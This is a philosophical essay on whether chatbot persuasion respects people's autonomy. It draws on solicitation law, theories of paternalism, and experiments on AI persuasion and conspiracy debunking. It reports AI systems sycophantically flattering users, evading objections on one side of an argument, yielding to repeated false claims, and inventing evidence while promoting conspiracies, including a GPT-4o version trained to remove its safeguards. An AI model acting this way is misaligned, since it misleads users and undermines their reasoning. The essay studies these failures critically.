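Finally, the justices objected that in-person solicitation usually has no witnesses, so nobody can reliably establish what happened. A chat can leave a complete transcript, so it is easier to check than a bedside visit, but it is still harder to supervise than a letter. In Shapero's case, the U.S. Supreme Court suggested that a state could require lawyers to file their letters with an agency. A state could also require the filing of a chatbot's system prompt, but not of replies the chatbot has yet to write.

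### Good reasons at the wrong time

The solicitation cases are mostly about pressure and deception. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even giving someone reasons can be paternalistic. Paternalism usually means interfering with a person's choices for her own good. Tsai argues that giving reasons can amount to this when the speaker does it because he distrusts her ability to judge, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is hers to decide.

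This can happen largely because of timing. Mitchell and Douglas report Tsai's view that an adviser who speaks too soon can get in the way of a person's direct engagement with the reasons that matter most. For the same reason, a philosophy teacher may hold back her opinion of an idea until her students have thought about it. If the undecided parent hears the agency's conclusion and six arguments for it before she has asked herself what worries her, she will probably spend her time on those arguments. She still makes the decision, and perhaps a better one than she would have made alone, but someone else has chosen which considerations she starts from.

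Philosophers who agree with Tsai that rational persuasion can be disrespectful disagree about why. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on his article, argues that such persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will, not because it undermines the value of her life. If only her will matters, a parent who asks a chatbot for the best arguments has little to complain about when she gets them. But she may still lose something if working things out for herself also has value.

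Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, roughly meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry to improve what she believes or knows. This describes a chatbot that interrupts to correct a parent's mistake about the vaccine better than one whose operator mainly wants the parent to book an appointment.

Tsai's argument could easily be taken too far. Galley (2026) argues in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that trying to change people's minds on moral matters by giving them reasons is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. On that view, a doctor who withholds his arguments from a parent because they might overwhelm her has not shown her respect. The two views are compatible if the doctor owes her both his reasons and time to think before and after she hears them.

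### What Mitchell and Douglas add

Mitchell and Douglas list five features that may make coercion or manipulation wrong, and then look for the same features in rational persuasion. The influence may interfere with a person's autonomy, lead her into a mistake, treat her as less than an equal, harm her, or come from someone who has no standing to influence her in that way.

In their example of missing standing, Bertha has just found out that she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, has a firm opinion and good arguments for it, and offers them unasked. If Alice speaks too early, she pushes Bertha to deliberate before Bertha had planned to. If she waits until Bertha has booked an appointment, her arguments imply that Bertha chose badly, and may leave Bertha doubting her ability to make such decisions. A close friend might say the same things without doing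 wrong. Alice might also do better if she offered her arguments as suggestions and made clear that the choice was Bertha's.

In the other two kinds of case, the speaker gives real reasons but misleads by leaving something out. A politician promises jobs to conservative voters without mentioning his support for gay rights, then announces that support at a gay and lesbian group's rally without mentioning his planned cuts to AIDS research. Daphne knows that a shop is closed but tells Charles only true things that suggest it is open, such as its usual hours.

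Mitchell and Douglas think the internet makes all this worse, partly because it is fast and can target messages precisely. In their online version of the example, Bertha has not searched for advice, but her activity resembles that of someone considering an abortion. A platform therefore shows her videos in which Alice, now an internet celebrity whom Bertha feels she knows, argues for one of the options. Those videos are one-way messages. Bertha can close them, but she can't tell Alice that she wants to think first. So the wrong that Mitchell and Douglas describe does not depend on conversation, and a critic of chatbots cannot use their argument to show that one-way messages are generally safer.

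### The vaccine example again

If the parent brings a list of questions to the agency's chatbot two weeks after the vaccination letter arrives, there is little reason to object under either argument, because she has had time to think, she has asked, and advising on vaccines is part of the agency's job.

If the chatbot messages her on the evening the letter arrives, and begins with a worry she once mentioned in a survey, the case comes closer to meeting Tsai's conditions. The officials who deployed the program might have done so because they think parents like her reason badly, and she might well read the message that way, even if the program itself doesn't distrust anyone. If she then declines the vaccine and the chatbot brings it up again whenever she logs in to see her test results, it repeats Alice's mistake of arguing too late.

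A leaflet that came with the letter would also reach her before she had thought about the question, but it would be less personal because every parent gets the same one. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) similarly argues that general legislation carries less risk of stigma and avoids a difficult dynamic with the person it is meant to help, because it is not based on detailed information about individuals. A leaflet seems to share this advantage, since no parent has to take it as a comment on her own judgment, though it can still be condescending to all of them.

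The parent's case also differs from Bertha's because the parent is deciding about her daughter's health, so the decision does not concern her alone in the way that Bertha's pregnancy concerns Bertha. This gives the agency a stronger claim to speak without being asked. If the appointment is tomorrow, the agency may also have reason to give advice that seems premature, because later advice might not arrive in time.

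### In defence of conversation

Someone reading a leaflet can set her own pace but not the topic. The recommendation may be in the headline, and she cannot ask to have it left out. In a chat, she can ask about the known side effects, say that she doesn't want advice yet, and leave. Used this way, a chatbot pre-empts her thinking less than the leaflet does.

This defence assumes that the chatbot does as she asks, but a system prompt written to persuade may work against that. The HPV trial cannot show how parents use the freedom to stop, because the researchers picked the subject and set a minimum time. But the parents wrote far less than the chatbot did, so people may often not use their power to steer a conversation.

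The case against premise 2 also makes one-way messages look too good by using a leaflet as the example. A parent might get a text about the vaccine every morning, or see advertisements for it on every site she visits, without any way to object. In Fane's case, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that even honest solicitation can be frequent or vehement enough to harass people. The rule on the Kansas Courts page accordingly forbids lawyers to solicit, even in writing, anyone who has told them to stop.

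Personal letters are also harder to put aside than leaflets. O'Connor dissented in Shapero's case too, and argued that people who rarely deal with the law would struggle to ignore a letter that seemed to come from a lawyer who knew about them and cared. The U.S. Supreme Court majority conceded that a personalised letter might make a reader overestimate how well the lawyer knew her case, or think her problem worse than it was. A letter that an AI writes from a parent's questionnaire carries the same risks. Mitchell, writing alone, argues that a sender who precisely targets mass messages can mislead people even if he uses only rational persuasion, because he chooses who sees which arguments.

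### Initiative, time and exit

Who starts the exchange matters, but it doesn't settle the question by itself. *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5*, a blog post about a book on paternalism, lists "invited versus uninvited" among the ways to tell harmless influence from troubling influence. But a government leaflet is uninvited, as were Shapero's letter and Fane's phone calls, and these were tolerable because recipients could take their time and easily say no. An invitation doesn't guarantee either freedom. Someone who accepts a free lunch from a company selling holiday apartments may have to argue with the salesman before she can leave.

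Whether a message or a conversation leaves a person more freedom therefore depends mostly on how much time she has and how easily she can leave. Who starts the conversation matters partly because a person who starts one can usually choose a moment when she has time and can easily stop. It also matters for the reason Tsai gives, since a person's question is evidence that she is ready to hear an answer. The less a speaker knows about whether she is ready, the easier he should make it to ignore him.

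A button that closes the window is not enough to give the parent a real exit. If the chatbot returns the next day, or if she can book her daughter's other appointments only by talking to it, she can't put it aside as she could a leaflet. The same blog post's list also contrasts competitive with monopolistic settings, which matters here because she can easily walk away from one adviser among many, but not from the only route to a doctor.

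Premise 2 therefore needs another restriction. An exchange leaves the verdict to a person's own reasoning better than a one-way message only if she can pause, refuse or end it about as easily as she could put the message down. A text chat can meet this condition more easily than a doctor's visit or a phone call. A parent who asks about side effects at ten at night, reads the reply twice and comes back on Sunday is as free as a reader, and she can still ask her next question. She loses some of that freedom if the chatbot messages her on Saturday to ask whether she has decided.

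## Whether an AI can be a partner in reasoning

Four features make exchange valuable. Answerability, reciprocity and sincerity belong to the speaker, while the fourth, endorsement, depends on the listener's own thinking. Premise 3 therefore holds only if a chatbot has the first three or if exchange with it can be valuable without them.

### Replies that miss the objection

A chatbot will reply to every question the undecided parent asks, at any hour and without getting impatient, but its replies may not answer the questions. A minister asked about hospital waiting lists, for example, can reply by talking about new nurses, and the questioner learns nothing about waiting lists.

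Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, measured how often a language model does this. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. The researchers told GPT-4o to maintain either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, or they gave it no position. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged from each transcript whether GPT-4o had taken up the participant's reasons. On a test sample, Gemini's judgments agreed with a human coder's about 92% of the time.

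When GPT-4o defended the view that feminism had not gone far enough, it addressed the reasons given by about 83% of the participants who disagreed. When it defended the opposite view, it did so for only 24.5% of those who disagreed, and it changed the subject to avoid an argument in more than half of its conversations with that group. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the opposite view conflicted with tendencies from the model's training, though they acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments for it. Participants rated the model about equally persuasive whichever side it took, so they may not have noticed that it was avoiding their arguments.

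This was one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Still, a chatbot may answer objections well on one side of a question and badly on the other, and a parent can't tell from the fluency of the replies which kind she is getting. If she notices that a reply has evaded her objection, she can restate it and see whether the next reply deals with it, which she can't do with a leaflet.

Answering well also requires finding out what the objection is. If a parent says vaccines make her uneasy, the right answer depends on whether she is thinking of side effects or a rude nurse. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), an interview about a persuasion experiment at the University of British Columbia, reports that human persuaders were better than GPT-4 at asking questions to learn about the other person, and that GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two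 the humans wrote.

Answerability also means that the speaker is obliged to respond, and a chatbot depends on other people to meet that obligation. A patient can complain about a doctor who brushes off a question. Nobody can hold the chatbot to account this way, but the parent can complain to the health agency, which could read the transcript and owes her an explanation if the chatbot failed to answer her question.

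### Holding firm and giving way without a reason

Suppose a parent tells the agency's chatbot that her daughter had a severe allergic reaction to the first dose of the vaccine. That is a good reason not to give the girl a second dose, and an adviser who was open to reasons would withdraw his recommendation. Another parent says four times that she has a bad feeling about the vaccine. The adviser should take her worry seriously and might ask what is causing it, but she hasn't yet told him anything that bears on whether the vaccine is safe. Reciprocity therefore requires him to be able to change his mind, and to do so because of the parent's reasons.

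A chatbot that followed an instruction to recommend the vaccine whatever the parent said would keep recommending it for the girl with the allergy. A sycophantic chatbot, one that agrees with or flatters the user whatever the merits, would tell both parents they were right. It would be correct about the allergy only by luck, and neither parent could learn anything from its agreement, because it would have agreed with anyone who pressed it.

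Researchers have observed models respond badly to pressure, both by dropping a position and by defending it harder. The MIT Sloan School of Management describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case. The harder they challenged its answer, the harder the model defended it. Holding a position against bad challenges is not a fault, and Socrates often did it. But pressure alone is not a reason to drop a position or to defend it harder.

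Some language models seem to give way under pressure much more often than others. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports on tests of seven models in which a user kept repeating the same false statement. The steadiest model endorsed it in 0.08% of its replies and the least steady in 12.3%. Some models went back and forth between accepting and rejecting it. Even the least steady model usually did not endorse the statement, but a model that changes its answer when the user has only repeated herself is not responding to a reason.

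*To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (2026), a post on work by Bozdag and colleagues, reports that language models changed how far they agreed with a claim when someone argued with them, and changed more as the conversation went on. This happened with both matters of opinion and misinformation. Models can therefore be persuaded, as reciprocity requires, but a model that a persistent user can talk into a falsehood is responding to something besides good reasons.

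Most everyday sycophancy is less dramatic. The user asks for an opinion and hears that she is right. *Они всегда на вашей стороне! Но именно это может разрушить отношения*, a Russian-language news report from Press.lv, describes a study which found that popular chatbots side with users almost 50% more often than people do. The chatbots even backed someone who had left litter in a park. After talking to an agreeable chatbot, people were less willing to admit a mistake or apologise, yet they preferred it to one that gave honest but unwelcome answers.

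An AI's disagreement may not make people less confident in their reasoning. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan experiment in which 482 American adults made a choice in an imagined dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. An AI then either supported or challenged their reasoning. Support made them more confident, while a challenge did not significantly reduce their confidence and made the AI seem more "machine-like". The AI responded only once, so participants could not argue back. But the result suggests that an AI's agreement can strengthen a belief even when it gives the person no new reason to hold it.

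### Agreeable and immovable at once

Frantzi and colleagues found sycophancy and persuasion in the same conversations, even though persuasion means leading the user's opinion rather than following it. They counted a conversation as sycophantic if the model reinforced the user's opinion and avoided any real challenge to it, for example by softening its disagreement until it had no force. By that standard, 98% of conversations were sycophantic when the model had no assigned position, and about 87% were when it had one.

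Yet participants' opinions moved towards whichever position the model defended. Compared with the control group, they moved 0.96 points on the 11-point scale when the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and 0.38 points the other way when it argued that feminism had gone too far. With no assigned position, the model still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

Sycophancy had no detectable association with how much people changed their views. It was associated with their feeling that the model agreed with them, that the conversation was pleasant and that the model was persuasive. Sycophancy may still have had an effect the researchers could not detect, because they did not assign it at random and had few conversations without it for comparison.

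Praise combined with stubbornness is worse for reciprocity than stubbornness alone. A parent who talks to an openly stubborn chatbot at least knows that it won't change its position. If the chatbot praises each of her points but keeps steering her towards the same conclusion, she may think they are working out the answer together, even though only her view can change.

The agency could instruct a chatbot to give the usual advice but withdraw it when a parent describes a real exception. That would give her some of the benefit of reciprocity, because a good objection would change the advice she gets. But the change would normally last only for her conversation. The chatbot would be the same for the next parent unless someone at the agency read the transcripts and rewrote the prompt, much as the agency might revise a leaflet.

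It is also unclear whether a model has a view to change. According to *From flattery to debate*, a University of South Florida news article, AI systems don't hold firm beliefs as people do, and they generate replies without tracking how confident they are or whether that confidence should change. Two researchers there, Onur Bilgin and John Licato, have built a framework that gives an AI system a belief and then exposes it to opposing views. Their project treats the lack of a stable belief as something engineers might fix. Until they do, a chatbot that says "you've convinced me" may have changed only its output.

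### Why people argue less with an AI

Many people already suspect that they can't change a chatbot's mind, and the suspicion affects how they talk to it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. In both groups, a language model wrote every reply, with instructions to argue for the opposite of the participant's first opinion, so any difference between the groups came from what people believed about their partner.

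Tomaino and Jung published the experiments in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Tomaino reports that people who thought they were talking with an AI openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino's own account gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't settle how much they would matter in practice.

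His explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than a person, and many described its position as hard-coded or said that it couldn't really hold an opinion. When the researchers tested this explanation by telling participants that the AI could be persuaded, participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when the researchers gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. The AI lost its advantage over the supposed human when participants received a one-way message.

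This last result also matters for premise 2. A conversation is supposed to protect the listener because she can object, but people who think they are talking to an AI seem to object less. They treat the chatbot a little more like a leaflet, which makes them more open to persuasion.

It is less clear whether they reason worse. Tomaino points out that someone who argues keeps producing reasons for what she already thinks, which makes her harder to persuade. Arguing less could therefore make her more open-minded. But if Mercier and Sperber are right that people reason best against an opponent, it could also mean that she lets weak arguments pass. The experiments were about when to exercise, which has no correct answer to check people's conclusions against, so they can't show which of these happened.

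Other researchers have found different effects of telling people that they face an AI. Stanford University (2025) reports a study by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to messages opposing their views when the messages were labelled as coming from an AI, because they thought AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. This seems to conflict with Tomaino's finding that the advantage disappears in one-way messages. Salvi and colleagues found that people who believed they were debating an AI were more likely to shift their opinions, according to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*. This was only a correlation, and some people may have concluded that their opponent was an AI because it had persuaded them.

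In two other studies, the AI label gave no advantage. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes one in which conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs about equally whether the researchers presented the chatbot as an AI or as an expert. In the other, which its researchers describe in Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?*, people changed their beliefs more if they thought they were talking to a human expert. These results may differ from Tomaino's because Tomaino's participants thought the human was another participant like themselves, and people probably argue more readily with an equal about exercise than with an expert about evidence.

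If the system prompt fixes a chatbot's position, telling people that it can be persuaded is a lie, even if the deployer's aim is to get them to argue back and think independently. The deployer could honestly invite them to look for weak points in what the chatbot says, and add that its recommendation will stay the same.

### Darwall's foot and Caligula's horse

Sincerity raises a different problem, because a speaker must believe something to be sincere about it. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) reports that on the dominant view, current language models have no beliefs, feelings or consciousness, so a model that outputs "I'm sorry" cannot be sorry. The paper bases a moral objection to many uses of chatbots on this lack of inner attitudes.

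The chatbot can't be insincere in the ordinary way either, since a liar says something other than what he believes. The agency's officials can supply some of the missing sincerity. If they believe the vaccine is safe and the chatbot gives their reasons, they vouch for its claims much as they vouch for those in a leaflet. But they can hardly vouch for its sympathy, because nobody at the agency knew about the parent's bad night when the chatbot said it was sorry to hear about it.

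The argument starts from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of how people make claims on one another. If a man is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move without showing that this would make the world better or appealing to his affection for you. Darwall calls this second-personal address. In making the demand, you rely on your authority as a fellow member of the moral community. You also recognise the man's standing, because the demand makes sense only if he can understand it and act on it freely. He may refuse if he thinks it is unjustified, but he ordinarily owes you a sincere reason.

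Van der Rijt and colleagues hold that dignity is the standing to make claims, and that respect for it must be mutual. If one person recognises another's authority over her but gets no such recognition in return, she has submitted to the other. A chatbot can produce the words of recognition but lacks the moral and rational capacities for it. They conclude that a person who treats a chatbot as an equal fails to respect herself, because she gives it a standing that it cannot give her.

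They compare her to the Roman senators in the legend that the emperor Caligula tried to make his horse, Incitatus, a consul. A horse with a title is perhaps funny, but having to treat his "advice" as a colleague's is humiliating. A chatbot is worse in one way, because unlike the horse it can fool people by appearing to respect them. It is also worse when people are pressured to take part. Thanking a toaster is harmless fun until an employer insists on it, and people increasingly find chatbots hard to avoid.

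The objection applies to only some uses. Van der Rijt and colleagues see no problem in asking a chatbot for a weather forecast, because the user is giving a command, much as she would to a cash machine. Asking which news sources on the Middle East are reliable is more doubtful, because the answer requires judgment. A complaint needs to go to someone who can acknowledge a wrong, and advice needs to come from someone who can take responsibility if it turns out badly. They think companion chatbots are the worst case.

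The undecided parent can ask the agency's chatbot how common fainting is after the injection without losing dignity. If she asks what it would do in her place, she is seeking advice from something that has neither a child nor a view of its own. To answer honestly, it would list what other parents have considered. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept this use, which they call a "life-FAQ", but object when the chatbot offers a recommendation as its own.

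A critic could reply that words of respect don't always confer authority. The parent may write "please" out of habit, or ask for the chatbot's opinion as a quick way to get a summary, while knowing that no one is there. Van der Rijt and colleagues concede that the risk may be smaller for someone who treats the chatbot as a retrieval engine, but they doubt that people can keep this up when designers fill the replies with signs of a person. That is partly a psychological claim. Tomaino's pilot studies count somewhat against it, since many participants said that an AI couldn't genuinely hold an opinion, though someone can say this in a survey and still feel understood when talking to a chatbot at midnight.

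The argument does identify a real risk. Neither a chatbot nor an ordinary leaflet respects its reader, but a chatbot can lead her to treat it as someone who does. A personal letter from an AI that begins "I understand your worry" carries the same risk, so the risk comes from imitating a person, not from conversation itself.

### A text that takes questions

The other side can accept nearly all of this and deny that it matters. On this view, the parent should think of a chatbot as a text she can question, not as a partner. Plato complained that a written page gives the same words back every time, and a chatbot doesn't have to be a person to avoid that defect. She can ask it what "safe" means for a child with allergies, and get a different explanation if she doesn't follow the first.

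A pupil can follow the proofs in a geometry textbook without asking whether the book is sincere or whether her objections could change its mind. Likewise, the slave boy in the *Meno* could check the diagram whatever Socrates' motives were. If respecting autonomy means letting a person weigh the reasons and decide for herself, then she needs only good material from outside and the chance to probe it. Simon describes persuasion in this way, as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject.

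If we treat a chatbot as a text rather than a partner, its failures of reciprocity are faults that other texts can have. A chatbot with a fixed position is like a lawyer's brief, which a judge can use well because she knows which side wrote it. A sycophantic chatbot is like an encyclopedia whose entries change to suit the reader's hopes, so it is useless for reference. In both cases, the reader needs to know what sort of text she has and whether it is accurate, and she can do without a partner whose mind can be changed.

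The absence of another person can even be an advantage. Unlike Callicles and Polus, the parent has nobody to oblige and no audience. She can ask a question she would be embarrassed to ask her doctor, call an argument stupid, or leave mid-sentence.

The view also fits some of what is known about why chatbots persuade. The philosopher Adina Roskies told Scientific American that it is encouraging that evidence persuades people more effectively than emotion or group loyalty. But she added that apparent facts sway people whether or not those facts are accurate. A parent can't check a claim about a vaccine trial line by line, as a pupil can check a proof, so her own reasoning protects her only as far as the claims are true or she can look them up. Everyone gets the same leaflet, so other readers can catch its errors, but she may be the only person who reads the chatbot's reply.

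Tomaino's experiments suggest another difficulty. His participants argued less with the AI because they thought of it as fixed, much as people think of a text. If people who see a chatbot this way stop challenging it, they lose some of the benefit of being able to challenge it. However, he didn't measure how often participants asked questions, and people who treat a chatbot like a reference work may ask it more questions even if they raise fewer objections.

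The view has to give up the claim that the AI itself shows respect. A textbook doesn't respect the pupil who learns from it, although its author may have respected her by setting out every step. Similarly, a health agency can respect parents by giving them a chatbot that answers accurately and addresses their objections, or fail to respect them by giving them one that flatters or evades. The argument's conclusion would then have to be that the agency respects a parent's autonomy better by offering her a text she can question than by sending her one she can't.

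## The conspiracy-debunking conversations

Defenders of chatbots as texts that take questions can cite DebunkBot, which argues people out of conspiracy theories and seems to have done some good. Bittel reports in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* that the paper describing it won the American Association for the Advancement of Science's Newcomb Cleveland Prize. But whether the conversations respected participants depends on what changed their minds, which could have been the evidence, trust in a machine or a friendly tone. The same researchers have since run experiments that help separate these explanations.

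### The original experiments

For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had led them to it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo summarized each person's theory in a sentence. Participants then rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only those who rated it at least 50.

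They randomly assigned these believers to discuss either their theory or something unrelated with GPT-4 Turbo. In the first group, the model received the participant's explanation as her opening message, along with her rating and an instruction to persuade her that the theory was false. The two exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, and then she rated the same sentence again.

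Belief fell further among people who discussed their theory than in the control group, by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. In both experiments, average belief fell by about a fifth among those who discussed their theory. In the first, about 27% of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group, so most still leaned towards their theory. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

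The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again ten days and two months after the conversation, and found no significant change from the ratings given straight after it. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the average effect would still have been 12.7 points.

A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

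Those effect sizes come from the 2024 version of the paper, which contained errors. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal issued an expression of concern after the researchers found inconsistencies in their data. In a notice for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Phelan explains that the rules for screening participants differed between the manuscript and the analysis, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand updated that dataset, *Data from* (2024), in September 2026. The corrected samples contain 748 and 1,346 people, and the revised summary still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The exact figures above may be slightly off, but the main result still holds after the correction and has been replicated twice.

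### Taking the conversation apart

Both replications are in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which tries to explain why the conversations worked. The chatbot may have given participants good evidence, or they may have deferred to a machine they believed to be neutral, or become less wary because the exchange was patient and friendly. Only the first explanation fits the idea that they endorsed the conclusion through their own reasoning.

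In Study 1, GPT-4 talked with 1,290 believers, each in one of eight versions of the experiment. One version closely copied the original and served as the baseline, and each of the others changed one thing.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Aim disclosed | Participants read that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
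| Debate | Participants read that they and the AI would each try to persuade the other | 11.9 |
| Inform only | The AI had instructions to describe the evidence, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The AI wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| No facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Evidence left out of the rated sentence | The sentence stated the theory without the participant's reasons for it | 13.3 |
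| Earlier rating | Participants rated their belief before describing their evidence in detail | 10.3 |

The last two versions tested whether the original result was just a product of how the researchers had measured belief. Neither showed any sign that it was.

Only the version without facts clearly differed from the baseline. Its prompt let the AI say that the theory was false, but forbade counterevidence, critical thinking and alternative explanations. The AI used stories and feelings instead. In 91% of its first messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders in the September 11 attacks. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions, where it said, for example, that the flag on the moon had a rod along its top edge to hold it out.

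This is reassuring for anyone who suspects that chatbots persuade by playing on emotions, at least for conspiracy theories. It doesn't show which part of the evidence mattered, because the ban removed sources and precise detail along with the facts.

Costello and colleagues also had another language model rate the AI's opening messages for 16 persuasive strategies. Belief fell further when the AI rebutted a participant's claims with evidence and logic, and when it cited credible sources and expert consensus. Building rapport, telling stories and appealing to empathy were not associated with larger drops in belief. These are only correlations, and the link with experts complicates the finding slightly, because Socrates would have counted a list of experts as witnesses, not reasoning.

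Participants' own explanations support this. Those whose belief had weakened mostly said that facts and logic had persuaded them, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. But people can be wrong about why they changed their minds, and someone who had deferred to the AI might still prefer to credit its arguments.

Across three experiments with 2,594 people, the conversation reduced belief by about 10.7 points among those whose trust in AI was well below average and 17.4 points among those whose trust was well above it. Trust therefore seems to have increased the effect without being necessary for it. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin et al., 2025) reports the experiment, already mentioned, in which an "expert" persuaded people about as well as an AI did. This is evidence that people weren't deferring to machines in particular, but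 they can defer to experts too.

### What the disclosure result can and cannot support

The version with the disclosed aim matters most for the dispute about autonomy because it tests whether the original effect depended on hiding that aim. When people knew that the AI was meant to change their minds, belief still fell by 9.1 points, only 1.8 points less than in the baseline (before adjusting for starting beliefs).

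But the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable loss. Each changed version had between 127 and 164 participants, so a comparison with the baseline had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the whole effect. The conversation kept an estimated 84% of its effect when participants knew the aim. The 95% credible interval, a range that probably contains the true figure given the researchers' statistical model, runs from 49% to 125%, so disclosure may have left the effect intact or cut it by half. Among the versions that did not clearly differ from the baseline, only the disclosed one has an interval that allows so large a loss.

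The disclosure was also muddled. Participants read that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was untrue, and in the next sentence they were asked to remember that it was "neutral and non-judgmental". Some may have concluded that a neutral judge had examined their theory and rejected it. Telling participants the aim without the reassurance would make a cleaner test.

The version in which the AI only informed people is better evidence that the effect doesn't require a persuasive aim. Its prompt asked the AI to describe the main evidence about the theory, explain why particular claims were true or false, and address in detail any claims the participant raised. The AI wrote with much less warmth than in the baseline, but belief fell by about as much. A moderate loss is possible here too, since the interval extends down to 69% of the baseline effect.

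### One message instead of three rounds

In Study 2, the researchers tested whether the conversation itself was necessary. They randomly assigned 903 believers to the usual dialogue about their theory, a single message from the AI, or an unrelated dialogue about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. This time the AI was GPT-5.2, a newer model. Belief fell 14.6 points after the dialogue about the theory, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the unrelated dialogue.

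After subtracting the change in the unrelated group, Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79% of the dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. On their model, there is a 97% chance that the dialogue reduced belief more than the message did, but only a 7% chance that its advantage was greater than 5 points. Study 2 could detect smaller differences than Study 1, but it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 4.6 points or more.

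More people dropped out of the dialogue group (5.1%) than the single-message group (0.8%). Counting everyone who dropped out as unmoved slightly narrows the gap between the two, with the dialogue 12.5 points ahead of the unrelated conversation and the single message 10.3 points ahead.

The single message was very different from a leaflet because it responded to the participant's own reasons. She had already written down her theory and why she believed it, and the AI replied to that, but she couldn't reply in turn. If she had written that the flag on the moon seemed to wave, the message could explain that a rod held it out, but she couldn't ask why the flag had ripples in it. Most of the effect remained without this back-and-forth.

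Most of the fall in belief happened without any back-and-forth, so it isn't proof of what dialogue achieves, although people often cite it that way. Experiments comparing dialogue with one-way messages on other subjects have had varied results.

A participant may still value the chance to object even when her objection makes no difference to her final rating, just as a defendant has good reason to want a right of appeal even if most appeals fail. The result may even help the case for dialogue, because it suggests that a deployer can let people argue back without weakening the message's effect, and might strengthen it slightly.

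### The same method in reverse

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose which side the AI would argue, and they had it debunk conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested what happens when the AI promotes them instead. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for it or against it.

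One participant gave a rating of 49 to the claim that the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released from aircraft, to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o had instructions to argue for the theory, so it agreed and made up evidence. The participant began by remarking that the chemicals seemed to affect more than behaviour, and by the end said that people needed to stand up to those in power. The rating rose to 99. In a second conversation, GPT-4o corrected the false claims, explaining among other things that the trails behind planes are contrails, or lines of condensation, and the rating fell to 10.

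The researchers picked this case as an illustration, and most people's beliefs changed much less. In the first study, they used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained further to remove its safeguards. Belief rose 13.6 points on average when it argued for a theory and fell 12.1 points when it argued against one. The second study used the standard version that OpenAI offered at the time. When instructed to promote a theory, it did so in 97% of conversations. The average effects were similar to those in the first study, with belief rising 11.9 points or falling 12.9. Neither study found a significant difference between the sizes of the two effects.

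Very large changes were more common toward the truth. In the first study, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. This may mean that true evidence is better at changing minds completely, although the researchers noticed the pattern only after collecting the data.

Participants in the first study didn't seem to notice that the promoting AI was less honest. They rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the debunking AI, found it more collaborative, and thought the two were about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that the debunking AI had to challenge people's judgment, while the promoting AI could agree with it. They also argue that people can't check facts during a conversation, so invented facts can persuade them as real ones do.

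### Safeguards for accuracy

In the third study, a simple safeguard was added to the system prompt, which instructed ordinary GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" whether it was debunking a conspiracy theory or promoting one. Debunking worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but promotion became much weaker and raised belief by only 4.6 points.

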